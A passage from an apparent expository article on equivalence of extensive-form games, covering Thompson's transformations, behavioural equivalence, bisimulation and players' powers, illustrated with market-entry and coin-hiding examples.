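└─ hides it in the cupboard → Ana*
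                              ├─ opens the desk     → finds nothing
                              └─ opens the cupboard → finds the key
```

Inflation splits the set again. The rule permits a split only between nodes that follow different moves by the same player at the same earlier information set. Ana has eight strategies in the inflated tree and four in the deflated one, but both reduce to two, one in which she finds the key and one in which she doesn't.

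Taken literally, the deflated tree describes someone who has forgotten where she put the key. Defenders of the transformation take an information set to record only what a player learns from the situation, to which she can add whatever she remembers or infers. On this reading, Ana knows her own plan, which includes the hiding place, so it makes no difference whether her information set also records it.

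Norman Dalkey developed this idea in 1953 by studying games inflated as far as possible. He wanted to know which trees have an equilibrium without randomisation whatever the payoffs at their endpoints. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.) Later work showed that a game with perfect recall cannot be inflated further. Together with Dalkey's theorem, this implies that a tree with perfect recall and no chance moves has such an equilibrium for all payoffs only if every player has perfect information.

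### The theorem and why it holds

Thompson's theorem covers finite trees that have no chance moves and no information set containing two nodes on the same path. (With such a set, a player couldn't tell whether they had already made the decision.) Two trees of this kind have the same reduced strategic form, up to relabelling, if and only if a finite sequence of the four transformations turns one into the other.

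Each transformation leaves the reduced strategic form unchanged, so two games connected by transformations have the same reduced form. The proof of the converse uses the transformations to turn every tree into a standard tree, in which each player moves once without seeing what the others do. The standard tree is the table of the reduced strategic form drawn as a tree, so two games with the same table have the same standard tree. The first game can then be turned into the second by converting it to the standard tree and reversing the steps that convert the second game.

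In the E-first tree from the distribution pair, for example, we can turn A's informed reply into a single uninformed choice by adding superfluous moves so that A always settles the replies to both of E's moves.

```
E
├─ left → A¹
│         ├─ left  → A²
│         │          ├─ left  → p
│         │          └─ right → p
│         └─ right → A²
│                    ├─ left  → q
│                    └─ right → q
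└─ right → A¹
           ├─ left  → A²
           │          ├─ left  → p
           │          └─ right → r
           └─ right → A²
                      ├─ left  → p
                      └─ right → r
```

The nodes marked A¹ form one information set, where A chooses the reply to E's left move, and those marked A² form another, where A chooses the reply to E's right move. Only one of the replies takes effect, and A doesn't know which. Inflation splits the A² nodes into those that follow "left" at A¹ and those that follow "right". A learns nothing between the two decisions, so coalescing can then merge them.

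```
E
├─ left → A*
│         ├─ left, left   → p
│         ├─ left, right  → p
│         ├─ right, left  → q
│         └─ right, right → q
└─ right → A*
           ├─ left, left   → p
           ├─ left, right  → r
           ├─ right, left  → p
           └─ right, right → r
```

A's four moves are now the four rows of the table for the E-first tree. In other games, the table may still contain duplicate strategies. Coalescing in reverse can put two identical moves behind a separate decision, which is superfluous and can be removed. Interchange removes any difference in the order in which the players move.

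Adding one superfluous move by E turns the A-first tree into a standard tree, in which each player has two moves. The two standard trees have tables of different sizes with no duplicates, so no sequence of transformations connects the distribution pair. By the theorem, then, the entry games are the same, but the A-first and E-first trees are different.

Sameness is transitive, so anyone who thinks the entry games differ has to reject at least one of the steps between them. Each step is small and supported by a plausible argument. This is perhaps the strongest support for the classical view, because a general feeling that timing matters isn't an objection to any particular step.

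### Outcomes or paths

The theorem treats endpoints with the same outcome as interchangeable. In *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger consider the case where every path through the tree counts as a separate result. In their example, player 1 can stop the game or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 has the same choice, and if player 2 continues, player 1 chooses once more. There are four paths, ω₁ to ω₄, and the reduced strategic form has three rows.

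| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| stop at once | ω₁ | ω₁ |
| continue, then stop | ω₂ | ω₃ |
| continue, then continue | ω₂ | ω₄ |

No tree with exactly four endpoints has this as its full table. Player 2 has two strategies and so can have only one decision. Player 1 has three and so can have only one decision, with three options. If player 1 moved first, two of these options would have to end the game, but the table has only one constant row. If player 2 moved first, one of their options would have to end the game, but neither column is constant.

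A simultaneous game can produce the table if it has six endpoints, some of which share an outcome. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger object that the extra endpoints change the problem. They conclude that one cannot reconstruct the original tree from the reduced strategic form without also knowing which strategies were merged.

The entry games raise the same issue. The hidden-entry tree has two paths to the monopoly, while the observed-entry tree has one. The two trees are the same game only if it makes no difference whether a monopolist has prepared for a price war that never happens.

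### Moves by chance

Thompson's theorem does not cover chance moves. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens extended it by adding two transformations, which Battigalli and colleagues describe as essentially versions of coalescing and superfluous moves for the chance player.

In *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*, the coalescing version replaces a chance move at the end of a game with an endpoint that gives each player their expected payoff. If the coin in the coin game is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other player, the toss becomes an endpoint worth ½ to each. This step needs payoffs as well as outcomes. It also assumes that the players care only about average payoffs, so someone who enjoys the suspense of a toss would not accept the replacement.

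A superfluous chance move does not affect the rest of the game. An example is a die roll that no player sees and that changes no outcome. De Bruin (1999), in *Game Transformations and Game Equivalence*, gave a uniform proof that all six transformations preserve the reduced strategic form.

Suppose only the entrant can see an irrelevant coin toss. The entrant then gains new strategies, such as entering on heads and staying out on tails. Merging duplicate strategies leaves these in place, because they don't duplicate the old ones. But the entrant could get the same results by randomising between entering and staying out, so a more drastic reduction, which deletes any strategy a player can imitate by randomising over others, would remove them. Kohlberg and Mertens's work on equilibrium relies on this reduction. If both firms saw the toss, the deletion would no longer work, because they could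 use the toss to coordinate and neither could reproduce that by randomising alone.

### Players who forget

Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argued that inflation-deflation changes the strategic features of a game. Battigalli and colleagues explain that this is because it does not preserve perfect recall. The deflated version of Ana's key problem breaks perfect recall, and a small addition to the story shows why this matters.

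Suppose Ben searches either the desk or the cupboard while Ana is away, and keeps the key if he finds it. If Ana can remember where she hid it, she can toss a coin to choose the hiding place and return to the same place later. She then gets the key back with probability ½, whatever Ben does.

If she forgets, she has to choose again. Let *p* be the probability that she hides the key in the desk, and *q* the probability that she later opens the desk. She gets the key back with probability

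- *pq* if Ben searches the cupboard
- (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if Ben searches the desk.

The smaller of these numbers is at most ¼, which she reaches by setting both *p* and *q* to ½. This is half the chance she could guarantee if she did not forget.

The reduced strategic form doesn't show this difference. In both versions, Ana could guarantee ½ by tossing a coin between the complete plans "desk, then desk" and "cupboard, then cupboard". But to follow the chosen plan, she has to remember which one the coin selected. With perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem rules out such discrepancies. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain, a player who randomises separately at each information set can then achieve anything she could achieve by randomising over complete plans. Inflation-deflation is therefore harmless if players carry their book of instructions with them, or send it to a lawyer, but not if they have to decide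 afresh at each information set.

Elmes and Reny also showed that the theorem holds without inflation-deflation, the disputed transformation. Interchange, coalescing and a modified version of adding a superfluous move are enough for finite trees with perfect recall, and every intermediate tree also has perfect recall. The conversion of the E-first tree above fails this requirement, since A forgets at A² what they chose at A¹, and only inflation restores the memory. *The strategic equivalence of extensive form games revisited* (Kasberger, 2013) reproduced the result in a different formal framework and found the three transformations necessary and sufficient. Rejecting inflation-deflation therefore does not separate the entry games, since both have perfect recall.

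Battigalli and colleagues welcome the repair because they regard memory as a personal trait, like preferences, that does not belong in the rules of a game. This view works well for individuals but less well for teams. Two bridge partners share a goal and can agree on a plan beforehand, but neither sees the other's cards. If we treat the partnership as a single player, that player "forgets" one partner's hand whenever it is the other's turn, and this forgetting is part of the rules.

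*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts a large class of two-player zero-sum games with such forgetful players into strategically equivalent games with perfect recall. Standard methods can then solve the converted game, but its size can be on the order of *b*^(*dk*), where *b* is the largest number of moves at any node, *d* is the depth of the tree and *k* measures how much a player can forget. Equivalent games are therefore not necessarily equally easy to solve.

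### Invariance as a test for theories of play

Kohlberg and Mertens used the transformations to judge theories of rational play. Many games have several equilibria, and game theorists have proposed refinements, which are stricter conditions meant to exclude the unreasonable ones. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a refinement should be invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer for all games with the same reduced strategic form. If the transformations leave the strategic problem unchanged, a theory whose recommendations change with them depends on how the game is drawn.

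Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger note that all known refinements defined on the tree do not meet this requirement, because an equilibrium can pass a refinement's test before a transformation and fail it afterwards. A natural reply is that the tree, unlike the table, contains the order in which players reason, from later moves to earlier ones.

Two results weaken that reply. In 1984, Eric van Damme showed that proper equilibrium, a refinement defined on the table alone, yields play that respects this backward reasoning in every tree with that table. Proper equilibrium assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, but make those that reduce their payoff more much less often than those that reduce it less. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson identified a property of information sets and subgames (the self-contained parts of a tree) called strategic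 independence. The reduced strategic form captures this property, so one can define counterparts of information sets and subgames from the table alone.

Current work still uses invariance as a requirement. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, start from three axioms. One requires each solution to contain an equilibrium that respects backward reasoning. Under the other two, adding irrelevant strategies or irrelevant players to the game must not change the solutions. For almost all payoffs, any theory that satisfies the axioms must select stable outcomes, which roughly means outcomes that survive every small disturbance of the players' strategies. Govindan and Wilson justify the invariance axioms by the principle that rational choice should be free of framing effects, meaning that it should not depend on how the same information is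 presented. They also concede that checking for stability in applications is very hard.

In *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025) apply the same standard to games in which players may have infinitely many actions, such as setting any price within a range. They prove a weak form of invariance for games that use a relaxed notion of probability, in which probabilities have to add up only over finitely many separate events. A counterexample shows that their definition needs further restrictions under ordinary probability.

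"Strategic equivalence" also has an unrelated meaning, a relation between payoff tables whose numbers may differ. Doubling all of one player's payoffs and adding ten to each changes the table but not which strategies are best for that player, so some authors call the old and new tables strategically equivalent. Tewolde and Conitzer study equivalence in this sense and show that, with three or more players, it is computationally hard to decide whether two tables always have the same best responses. Thompson's transformations instead connect different trees that share a single reduced table.

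## Order and observation matter: behavioural equivalence

Thompson's transformations turn observed entry into hidden entry without using the firms' payoffs. The two games are harder to accept as the same once the firms have payoffs, because an incumbent that has seen a rival enter is in a different position from one that has not. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the entrant's first.

| Either tree | Incumbent: fight | Incumbent: share |
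|---|---|---|
| Entrant: stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant: enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

### The threat to fight

Without randomisation, this table has two equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares the market. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Neither firm could gain by changing only its own strategy in this second equilibrium, because entering would give the entrant −1 instead of 0, and the incumbent gets 2 whether it plans to fight or to share.

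In the observed-entry game, the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out depends on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. If the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would share, because it would get 1 rather than −1. The entrant can work this out in advance, so it enters. Game theorists call the threat not credible and exclude it with subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) presents subgame perfection as a refinement that takes the order of moves into account, and illustrates it with an entry deterrence game.

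In the hidden-entry game, the incumbent chooses whether to fight without seeing whether the entrant has entered, so the part of the tree that follows entry is not a subgame. If the incumbent expects the entrant to stay out, planning to fight does not lower its payoff. Subgame perfection therefore allows an equilibrium in which the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out.

It might seem that subgame perfection simply demands more rationality than ordinary equilibrium does. Bonanno (1994), in *Information, rational beliefs and equilibrium refinements*, instead keeps the standard of rationality fixed and varies what the players learn. At every point in the tree, each player has information about which endpoints remain possible and believes that the game will end at a particular one of them. A set of such beliefs is rational if it meets four conditions:

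- Players change a belief only when new information contradicts it.
- Players do not change their minds about where they were in an information set just because they have made a move there.
- Players do not expect to make a move if they believe another would give them a better result.
- If other players believe that the game has reached someone's information set, they expect the same move there as that player does.

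If the incumbent sees the entrant enter, only the price war and the shared market remain possible, so the incumbent cannot rationally expect to fight. If entry is hidden, the incumbent can still believe that the entrant has stayed out, so it can rationally expect to choose "fight". Bonanno proves a general version of this for games with perfect recall, no chance moves and no randomisation. If we convert a game into a simultaneous one, the four conditions yield exactly its equilibria. If the conversion preserves the subgames, the conditions yield exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. The conditions are stricter still when applied to the original tree. Bonanno concludes that the tree may matter because it specifies what players learn during play.

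### What the table can recover

A defender of the strategic form does not have to accept the threat either. Sharing weakly dominates fighting for the incumbent, because the two strategies give the same payoff if the entrant stays out and sharing gives more if the entrant comes in. A cautious incumbent therefore has no reason to plan a fight, and an entrant that expects this will enter. This argument uses only the table, so it applies to both trees.

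Bicchieri and Schulte (1996) show in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* that the agreement between tree and table extends beyond this example. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. Bicchieri and Schulte define a version of admissibility for decisions made during play, and consider players who all reason this way and expect the others to do so. In finite games with perfect recall, these players arrive at the same strategies whether they reason from the tree or from the table.

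Swinkels and colleagues recover more of the tree through strategic independence. Roughly, a decision is strategically independent if a player can choose how to respond to some of the other players' strategies without limiting their own options against the rest. The incumbent's choice has this property because it matters only after entry. Swinkels and colleagues use such structures to define counterparts of subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium (which also specifies beliefs at each information set) and forward induction (which draws conclusions about players' intentions from their earlier moves).

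This reply gives the expected answer for observed entry, but also for hidden entry, where the case for it is weaker. An incumbent that has seen a rival enter loses 2 by fighting instead of sharing, whereas one that is certain nobody will enter loses nothing by planning to fight. Weak dominance rules out that plan only because it requires the incumbent to guard against entry that it considers impossible.

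A procedure based on strict dominance does distinguish the two games. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (Liu, 2019) studies one that Andrés Perea introduced. At each information set, it uses only the strategies that can lead there, and eliminates those that are strictly worse than an alternative at that information set or at a simultaneous or later one. In the observed-entry game, it eliminates fighting, which gives the incumbent −1 instead of 1 after entry, and then staying out, which gives the entrant 0 instead of 1. In the hidden-entry game, it eliminates nothing. The incumbent's information set there includes the case in which the entrant stays out and both options give the incumbent 2, so fighting is not strictly worse.

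Those two payoffs are also tied for a different reason in each tree. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger distinguish ties caused by a tree's structure from coincidental ties. If the entrant stays out in the observed-entry tree, the incumbent's two strategies give equal payoffs because they lead to the same endpoint. In the hidden-entry tree, they lead to different endpoints that happen to have equal payoffs.

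Suppose that preparing for a price war impresses the incumbent's investors, so that a monopolist that has prepared gets 2.1 instead of 2. In the hidden-entry game, fighting becomes the incumbent's only best response to an entrant that stays out. Sharing no longer dominates fighting, and either firm would lose by departing alone from the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out. The observed-entry tree cannot represent this change, because the incumbent makes no choice unless the entrant enters. The two games therefore share a table only if the incumbent's choice does not affect payoffs when the entrant stays out. This is perhaps the best reason to treat them as different.

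A tree can also show the analyst how to solve a game when the table does not. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An extensive game as a guide for solving a normal game*, show that if a game can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies, this elimination is equivalent to backward reasoning in some tree, which shows how to carry it out.

### A table of paths

Battigalli and colleagues keep the idea of a table but fill its cells with complete paths through the tree instead of outcomes. They consider finite trees with perfect recall and no chance moves, and they allow several players to move at the same node. Let *S* be the set of all combinations of strategies, *Z* the set of paths from the start of the tree to an endpoint, and ζ: *S* → *Z* the function that gives the path for each combination. Two strategies *sᵢ* and *sᵢ*′ of player *i* are behaviourally equivalent if

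ζ(*sᵢ*, *s*₋ᵢ) = ζ(*sᵢ*′, *s*₋ᵢ)

for every combination *s*₋ᵢ of the other players' strategies. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this happens exactly when the two strategies allow the player to reach the same information sets of their own and prescribe the same moves there. They can differ only in instructions that the player's own earlier moves make irrelevant.

A structurally reduced strategy is a class of behaviourally equivalent strategies, such as the two that keep a firm out of a market but name different shops. Which strategies merge depends only on the tree. In the game where Ana hides a key and remembers where she put it, her eight strategies reduce to four, one for each combination of hiding place and search. Merging by outcome would leave only two, because the outcome includes whether she finds the key but not where she looks.

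Two trees are behaviourally equivalent if their reduced tables match up to relabelling. More precisely, we need a one-to-one map *fᵢ* between each player's reduced strategies in the two trees, and a one-to-one map *g* between the paths, such that

*g*(ζ(*s*)) = ζ′(*f*(*s*))

for every combination *s* of reduced strategies. Here ζ and ζ′ are the path functions of the two trees, and *f* applies the maps *fᵢ* to all the players' strategies. In other words, if the players follow corresponding plans, they take corresponding paths. If corresponding paths also have the same outcomes, the two games have the same reduced strategic form. The entry pair shows that the converse is false.

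| | Observed: fight | Observed: share | Hidden: fight | Hidden: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | path 1 | path 1 | path 1 | path 2 |
| Enter | path 2 | path 3 | path 3 | path 4 |

The observed-entry tree has three paths and the hidden-entry tree has four, so no one-to-one map *g* exists. For the same reason, no such map exists between the A-first tree and the E-first tree in the distribution pair.

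The two trees differ even when they have the same number of paths. If we add a pointless move for the incumbent after it sees the entrant stay out, the observed-entry tree also has four paths. But the incumbent can now reply separately to each of the entrant's moves, so it has four reduced strategies, compared with two in the hidden-entry tree. This difference is due only to what the incumbent sees.

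Behavioural equivalence rules out one of Thompson's steps between the entry games, the addition of a superfluous move, because a new choice always creates new paths. If Ana presses one of two disconnected buttons and nobody sees which, her choice still doubles the number of paths, so the tree is not equivalent to the one without the buttons. Someone who considers that choice meaningless will think the rule separates trees that should count as the same.

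### The theorem

Coalescing, as in Thompson's list, and simultanizing, a variant of interchange, are together enough to connect any two behaviourally equivalent trees. Simultanizing applies when every path through a node later reaches the same information set of a player who does not move at that node. That player will face the same choice whatever happens in between, and will learn nothing about it, so we can move the choice back to the earlier node. In the coin game, for example, Ben hiding the coin and Ana naming a hand become one simultaneous move. We get the usual interchange by making two moves simultaneous and then separating them in the opposite order.

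Battigalli and colleagues prove that two trees are behaviourally equivalent if and only if a finite sequence of these transformations and their inverses turns one into the other. They also prove that every tree has a unique minimal form, up to relabelling, in which neither transformation applies. Two trees are equivalent exactly when they have the same minimal form.

A variant of the entry game shows how different orders of simplification can lead to the same result. In this variant, after entering, the entrant chooses the size of its shop without knowing whether the incumbent has decided to fight.

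```
Entrant
├─ stay out → path 1
└─ enter → Incumbent
           ├─ fight → Entrant*
           │          ├─ small shop → path 2
           │          └─ large shop → path 3
           └─ share → Entrant*
                      ├─ small shop → path 4
                      └─ large shop → path 5
```

We can first make the incumbent's choice and the choice of shop simultaneous, and then merge the entrant's two decisions. Or we can merge the entrant's decisions immediately, after which there is nothing left to make simultaneous. Both routes end with this tree:

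```
Entrant
├─ stay out → path 1
├─ enter with a small shop → Incumbent*
│                            ├─ fight → path 2
│                            └─ share → path 4
└─ enter with a large shop → Incumbent*
                             ├─ fight → path 3
                             └─ share → path 5
```

The incumbent still sees whether the entrant has come in, but not which shop it has chosen. Under Riggins and McPherson's definition of agency equivalence, by contrast, the order of pruning can change the final tree.

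The proof reconstructs the minimal tree from the table of paths. For each player, we try to divide their plans into groups that lead to separate sets of paths, whatever the others do. If this is possible, the player moves at the start, and each group in the finest division is one move. We then repeat this for the paths that remain possible after each combination of moves. Positions where a player faces the same division belong to the same information set.

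For observed entry, staying out leads only to path 1, and entering leads only to path 2 or 3. The two choices have no path in common, so the entrant moves at the start. The incumbent's two plans both allow path 1, so it cannot move yet. After entry, one plan leads to path 2 and the other to path 3, so the incumbent moves then. For hidden entry, fighting leads to paths 1 and 3, while sharing leads to paths 2 and 4. The incumbent's plans have no path in common, and neither do the entrant's, so both firms move at the start. The table of paths therefore determines the order of moves and what the players observe, except for differences that are irrelevant under the two transformations.

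The same method works for the three-row table that Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger used to show that a reduced form need not be the full table of any tree. Player 1's plans first divide into stopping and continuing, then player 2 has the same choice, and then player 1 chooses again. This recovers their original tree. But if the original had split a single decision into two steps, the method would recover only the one-step version.

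Battigalli and colleagues do not claim that every theory of rational play should respect this equivalence. Several versions of extensive-form rationalizability respect it, because they require a plan to be a best response only at the information sets it allows the player to reach. Subgame perfection is invariant under simultanizing and interchange but not under coalescing.

Coalescing can also change predictions about less sophisticated players. In *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, Battigalli (2026) considers a model in which some players choose at random and others reason about them to varying depths. In one example, player 1 can take a safe option that gives both players 2, or trust player 2, who must then make two successive correct choices for both to get 7. Otherwise both get 0. If player 1 expects player 2 to choose at random, trusting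 gives player 1 an average of 7 × ¼ = 1.75, so player 1 takes the safe option. Merging player 2's choices into a single choice among three options produces a behaviourally equivalent tree, but the average from trusting rises to 7 × ⅓ ≈ 2.33, so player 1 trusts.

### Keeping only interchange

A finer rule also excludes coalescing. Bonanno's *Set-theoretic equivalence of extensive-form games* (1992) represents a game in set-theoretic form, where each move is a choice between sets of endpoints. In the coin game, Ben chooses between the set of two endpoints where the coin is in his left hand and the set of two where it is in his right. He has the same choice whether he moves before or after Ana, so the two orders have the same set-theoretic form.

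By contrast, Bonanno counts the two-step and one-step versions of the entrant's choice of shop as different games. In the two-step version, the firm first chooses between one endpoint and a set of two, and then between those two. In the one-step version, it chooses among three single endpoints. Two different trees have the same set-theoretic form exactly when they differ only in the order of moves that are in effect simultaneous, and interchange alone can then turn one into the other.

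| Pair of trees | Same set-theoretic form | Behaviourally equivalent | Same reduced strategic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben hides the coin first, or Ana writes her guess first | yes | yes | yes |
| Firm decides on entry and shop in two steps, or in one | no | yes | yes |
| Observed entry, or hidden entry | no | no | yes |
| A moves first, or E moves first | no | no | no |

All three rules accept interchange, but even this transformation may remove a difference that matters to the players, because only the first mover can fear or hope to be spied on. Battigalli and colleagues give this as a reason to allow simultaneous moves at one node, so that modellers don't have to impose an order where none exists. Their equivalence still treats the simultaneous version and both sequential versions as the same.

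The coin game shows how the fear of spies could matter. Suppose whoever moves second has a small probability ε of seeing what the other player did. If Ben hides the coin first, Ana wins if she peeks and has an even chance otherwise, so her chance of winning is ½ + ε/2. If she writes down her guess first, Ben might peek, and her chance falls to ½ − ε/2. The two orders are equivalent only if ε is zero. A game with peeking may need a different tree, but someone who is not sure that the moves are secret would still want to know who goes first.

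Imposing an order can also remove a symmetry. In rock-paper-scissors, the players have identical roles, but a sequential tree makes one of them the first mover. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* (Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg, 2000) constructs a "canonical" tree for every strategic form that preserves all the symmetries of that form.

Interchange also creates a problem for theories in which players reason about the future differently from the past. Suppose Ana secretly picks red or blue, and Ben and Clara then each write down a number without seeing what anyone else has done. Interchange lets us put Clara before Ben if Ana picks red, while leaving Ben before Clara if Ana picks blue. Ben's information set is then both before and after Clara's, so a procedure that works backwards no longer determines whose decision to consider first.

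Liu gives this as a reason to restrict interchange, and disagrees with Kohlberg and Mertens's claim that such transformations are irrelevant to correct decisions. Liu forbids interchanges that make information sets cross in this way. Coalescing and the restricted interchange are enough to connect any two behaviourally equivalent trees without such crossings.

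## Matching moves or matching powers

Another way to decide whether two games are the same is to choose a language for describing games and check whether any sentence in it is true of one game but false of the other. A language that describes individual moves tells more games apart than one that describes only what players can achieve in the end. Van Benthem pairs each language with a direct way of comparing games that tells the same games apart.

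### Matching move by move

In the most detailed of these languages, sentences describe positions in a game. The basic sentences state whose turn it is or which outcome the players have reached. Two operators, ◇ and □, describe the positions one move ahead. The sentence ◇φ is true at a position if some move leads to a position where φ is true, and □φ is true if every move does. For example, □◇p is true at the start of the E-first tree because A can answer either of E's moves by ending the game at p. The language can therefore describe strategies as well as single moves.

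The sentence ◇(◇q ∧ ◇r) separates the distribution pair. It is true if some move leads to a position from which q and r are both one move away. In the A-first tree, A's move to the right leads to such a position. In the E-first tree, each of E's moves leads to a choice between p and one other outcome, so the sentence is false.

The comparison that goes with this language is bisimulation. A relation *Z* between the positions of two games is a bisimulation if three conditions hold whenever *Z* links a position *x* in one game to a position *y* in the other:

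- The same basic sentences are true at *x* and *y*.
- For every move from *x* to some *x*′, there is a move with the same label from *y* to some *y*′, and *Z* links *x*′ to *y*′.
- For every move from *y*, there is a matching move from *x* in the same sense.

Two games are bisimilar if a bisimulation links their starting positions. The distribution pair fails the first condition because A moves first in one tree and E in the other. Even if we ignored turns, the trees would not be bisimilar, because the A-first tree has an opening move that ends the game and the E-first tree has none.

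For finite games, two positions are bisimilar exactly when the same sentences are true at both, provided the language also has operators for particular moves, such as "some move to the left". If a bisimulation links the positions, every move from one has a counterpart from the other, so the same sentences are true at both. For the converse, suppose the same sentences are true at *x* and *y*, but *x* has a move to some *x*′ and no move of the same kind from *y* leads to a position where the same sentences are true as at *x*′. Then for each position that those moves from *y* lead to, some sentence is true at *x*′ and false there. Because the game is finite, we can join these sentences with "and" into one sentence φ. Then "some move of this kind leads to a position where φ is true" is true at *x* and false at *y*, which contradicts the assumption.

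Bisimulation doesn't depend on how often a diagram repeats a position. In tic-tac-toe, X can take a corner and then the centre, or the centre and then the corner. If O makes the same reply in between, both routes lead to the same board. A tree shows this board twice, while a diagram of all boards shows it once, but the two diagrams are the same game under bisimulation. Duplicate moves also make no difference if they have the same label and lead to bisimilar positions.

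Van Benthem notes that bisimulation between trees comes close to requiring identical shape. Adding a compulsory declaration at the end of each turn makes a game no longer bisimilar to the original, and so does splitting a decision into two steps. Labels must match too, so tic-tac-toe and 3-to-15 are bisimilar only after someone translates the names of the moves. Bisimulation is therefore more useful for comparing compact descriptions of a game than for comparing game trees.

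A coarser version, alternating bisimulation, treats consecutive moves by one player as a single move. Like coalescing, it equates the two versions of the firm's choice of shop. But it still distinguishes trees by when control passes from one player to another. Suppose E makes a move and then someone chooses between b and c. When E makes both moves, E can settle on b or c at either step without making a difference. The timing matters when A moves second, because E either decides the result in advance or leaves it to A. The two trees in the distribution pair are still not equivalent under this version.

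### What each player can force

A much coarser language describes only the outcomes that players can force. A set of outcomes is a power of a player if the player has a strategy that guarantees an outcome in the set, whatever the others do. We can find the powers in the distribution pair by listing the outcomes that each strategy leaves possible.

| Tree | A's strategies | E's strategies |
|---|---|---|
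| A-first | left: {p}; right: {q, r} | left: {p, q}; right: {p, r} |
| E-first | left, left: {p}; left, right: {p, r}; right, left: {p, q}; right, right: {q, r} | left: {p, q}; right: {p, r} |

E's entries are the same in both trees. A has two extra sets in the E-first tree, {p, r} and {p, q}, but they add no new powers, because a player who can force p can also force "p or r" and "p or q", which are weaker. A's powers in both trees are {p}, {q, r} and every larger set that contains one of them, so the two trees are power equivalent.

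This agreement explains the connection with the distributive law. Suppose p, q and r are statements, and E wants the game to end at a true statement while A wants it to end at a false one. A logical formula is true exactly when E can force a win in the corresponding game. In either tree, E can force a win if p and q are both true, or if p and r are both true. The formulas "p and (q or r)" and "(p and q) or (p and r)" are both true under these same conditions.

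The powers of two players always satisfy certain conditions:

- Non-emptiness: each player has at least one power.
- Monotonicity: any set of outcomes that contains a power is also a power.
- Consistency: each power of one player has an outcome in common with each power of the other.

Consistency holds because the players could otherwise force the game to end in two places at once. With perfect information, a fourth condition holds:

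- Determinacy: if one player cannot force an outcome in a set *X*, the other can force an outcome outside *X*.

Every finite two-player game with perfect information and no draws is determined, meaning that one player has a winning strategy (Zermelo's theorem). Determinacy can fail when moves are hidden, as in the guessing stage of the coin game, where neither Ana nor Ben can force a win.

The conditions are also sufficient. Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist (2017) state in *A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic* that two lists of sets are the powers of two players in some game if and only if they satisfy the first three conditions. The lists are the players' powers in some game with perfect information if and only if they satisfy all four.

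The proof for perfect information uses a game with two moves. A names a set from A's list, and E picks an outcome from that set. This gives A the right powers by construction. E can force exactly those sets that share an outcome with every set A can name, and consistency and determinacy ensure that these are the sets on E's list.

If we apply this construction to the distribution pair and leave out the redundant larger sets, we get the A-first tree when A starts and the E-first tree when E starts. In the A-first tree, A names {p} or {q, r} and E picks from that set. In the E-first tree, E names {p, q} or {p, r} and A picks from that set. The trees are the two standard ways of drawing the same powers.

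But equal powers do not ensure that players will reach the same result. Van Benthem and colleagues give an example in which the outcomes have these payoffs:

| Outcome | A's payoff | E's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 3 |
| r | 2 | 2 |

In the A-first tree, E would choose q if given the chance. A expects this and ends the game at p. In the E-first tree, E can move right, which removes q, and A then prefers r to p. Both players do better when E moves first, because E can rule out q before A chooses. Power equivalence counts the two trees as the same despite this difference.

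Powers also leave out what players can achieve before the game ends. In the A-first tree, A can bring the game to a position where E can choose to force q or to force r. No such position exists in the E-first tree. A language that describes powers over intermediate positions therefore distinguishes the two trees again, even without referring to particular moves.

### What a player leaves to others

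Because any set that contains a power also counts as a power, {p, q} is a power of A in both trees, but for different reasons. In the E-first tree, A can answer "left" with q and "right" with p, which rules out r and lets E choose between p and q. In the A-first tree, A can guarantee "p or q" only by choosing p, which leaves E no chance to choose q.

Van Benthem and colleagues record this difference with basic powers. A basic power is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible when a player follows one strategy, so adding outcomes that cannot occur is no longer allowed. The table of strategies above shows that A has two basic powers in the A-first tree ({p} and {q, r}) and four in the E-first tree ({p}, {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r}). The two trees are therefore not equivalent by this standard.

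Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames*, illustrate the same point with two robots that control a warehouse gate. Robot *a* can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot *b*. Delegation works in one version of the example, but in the other it is broken and always closes the gate. Robot *a* can force the same sets of outcomes in both versions, but only working delegation gives it the basic power {open, closed}. Dropping monotonicity is useful because a list of guarantees cannot represent the ability to hand a decision to someone else.

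The language for basic powers has a two-part operator that states what a player's strategy guarantees and lists possibilities the strategy leaves open. "A can guarantee p or q while leaving each of them possible" is true of the E-first tree and false of the A-first tree. The weaker statement "A can guarantee p or q" is true of both trees.

A's extra basic powers depend on seeing E's move. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that if A must reply without seeing it, only the strategies "left, left" and "right, right" remain, and these give A the basic powers {p} and {q, r}. The E-first tree then gives the players the same basic powers as the A-first tree. The entry games are related in the same way, since observed entry has the shape of the A-first tree and the hidden-entry game with the incumbent moving first has the shape of this modified E-first tree.

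Basic powers have their own representation theorem. Van Benthem and colleagues keep non-emptiness and consistency, and replace monotonicity with a new condition:

- Exhaustiveness: every outcome in a basic power of one player also belongs to some basic power of the other.

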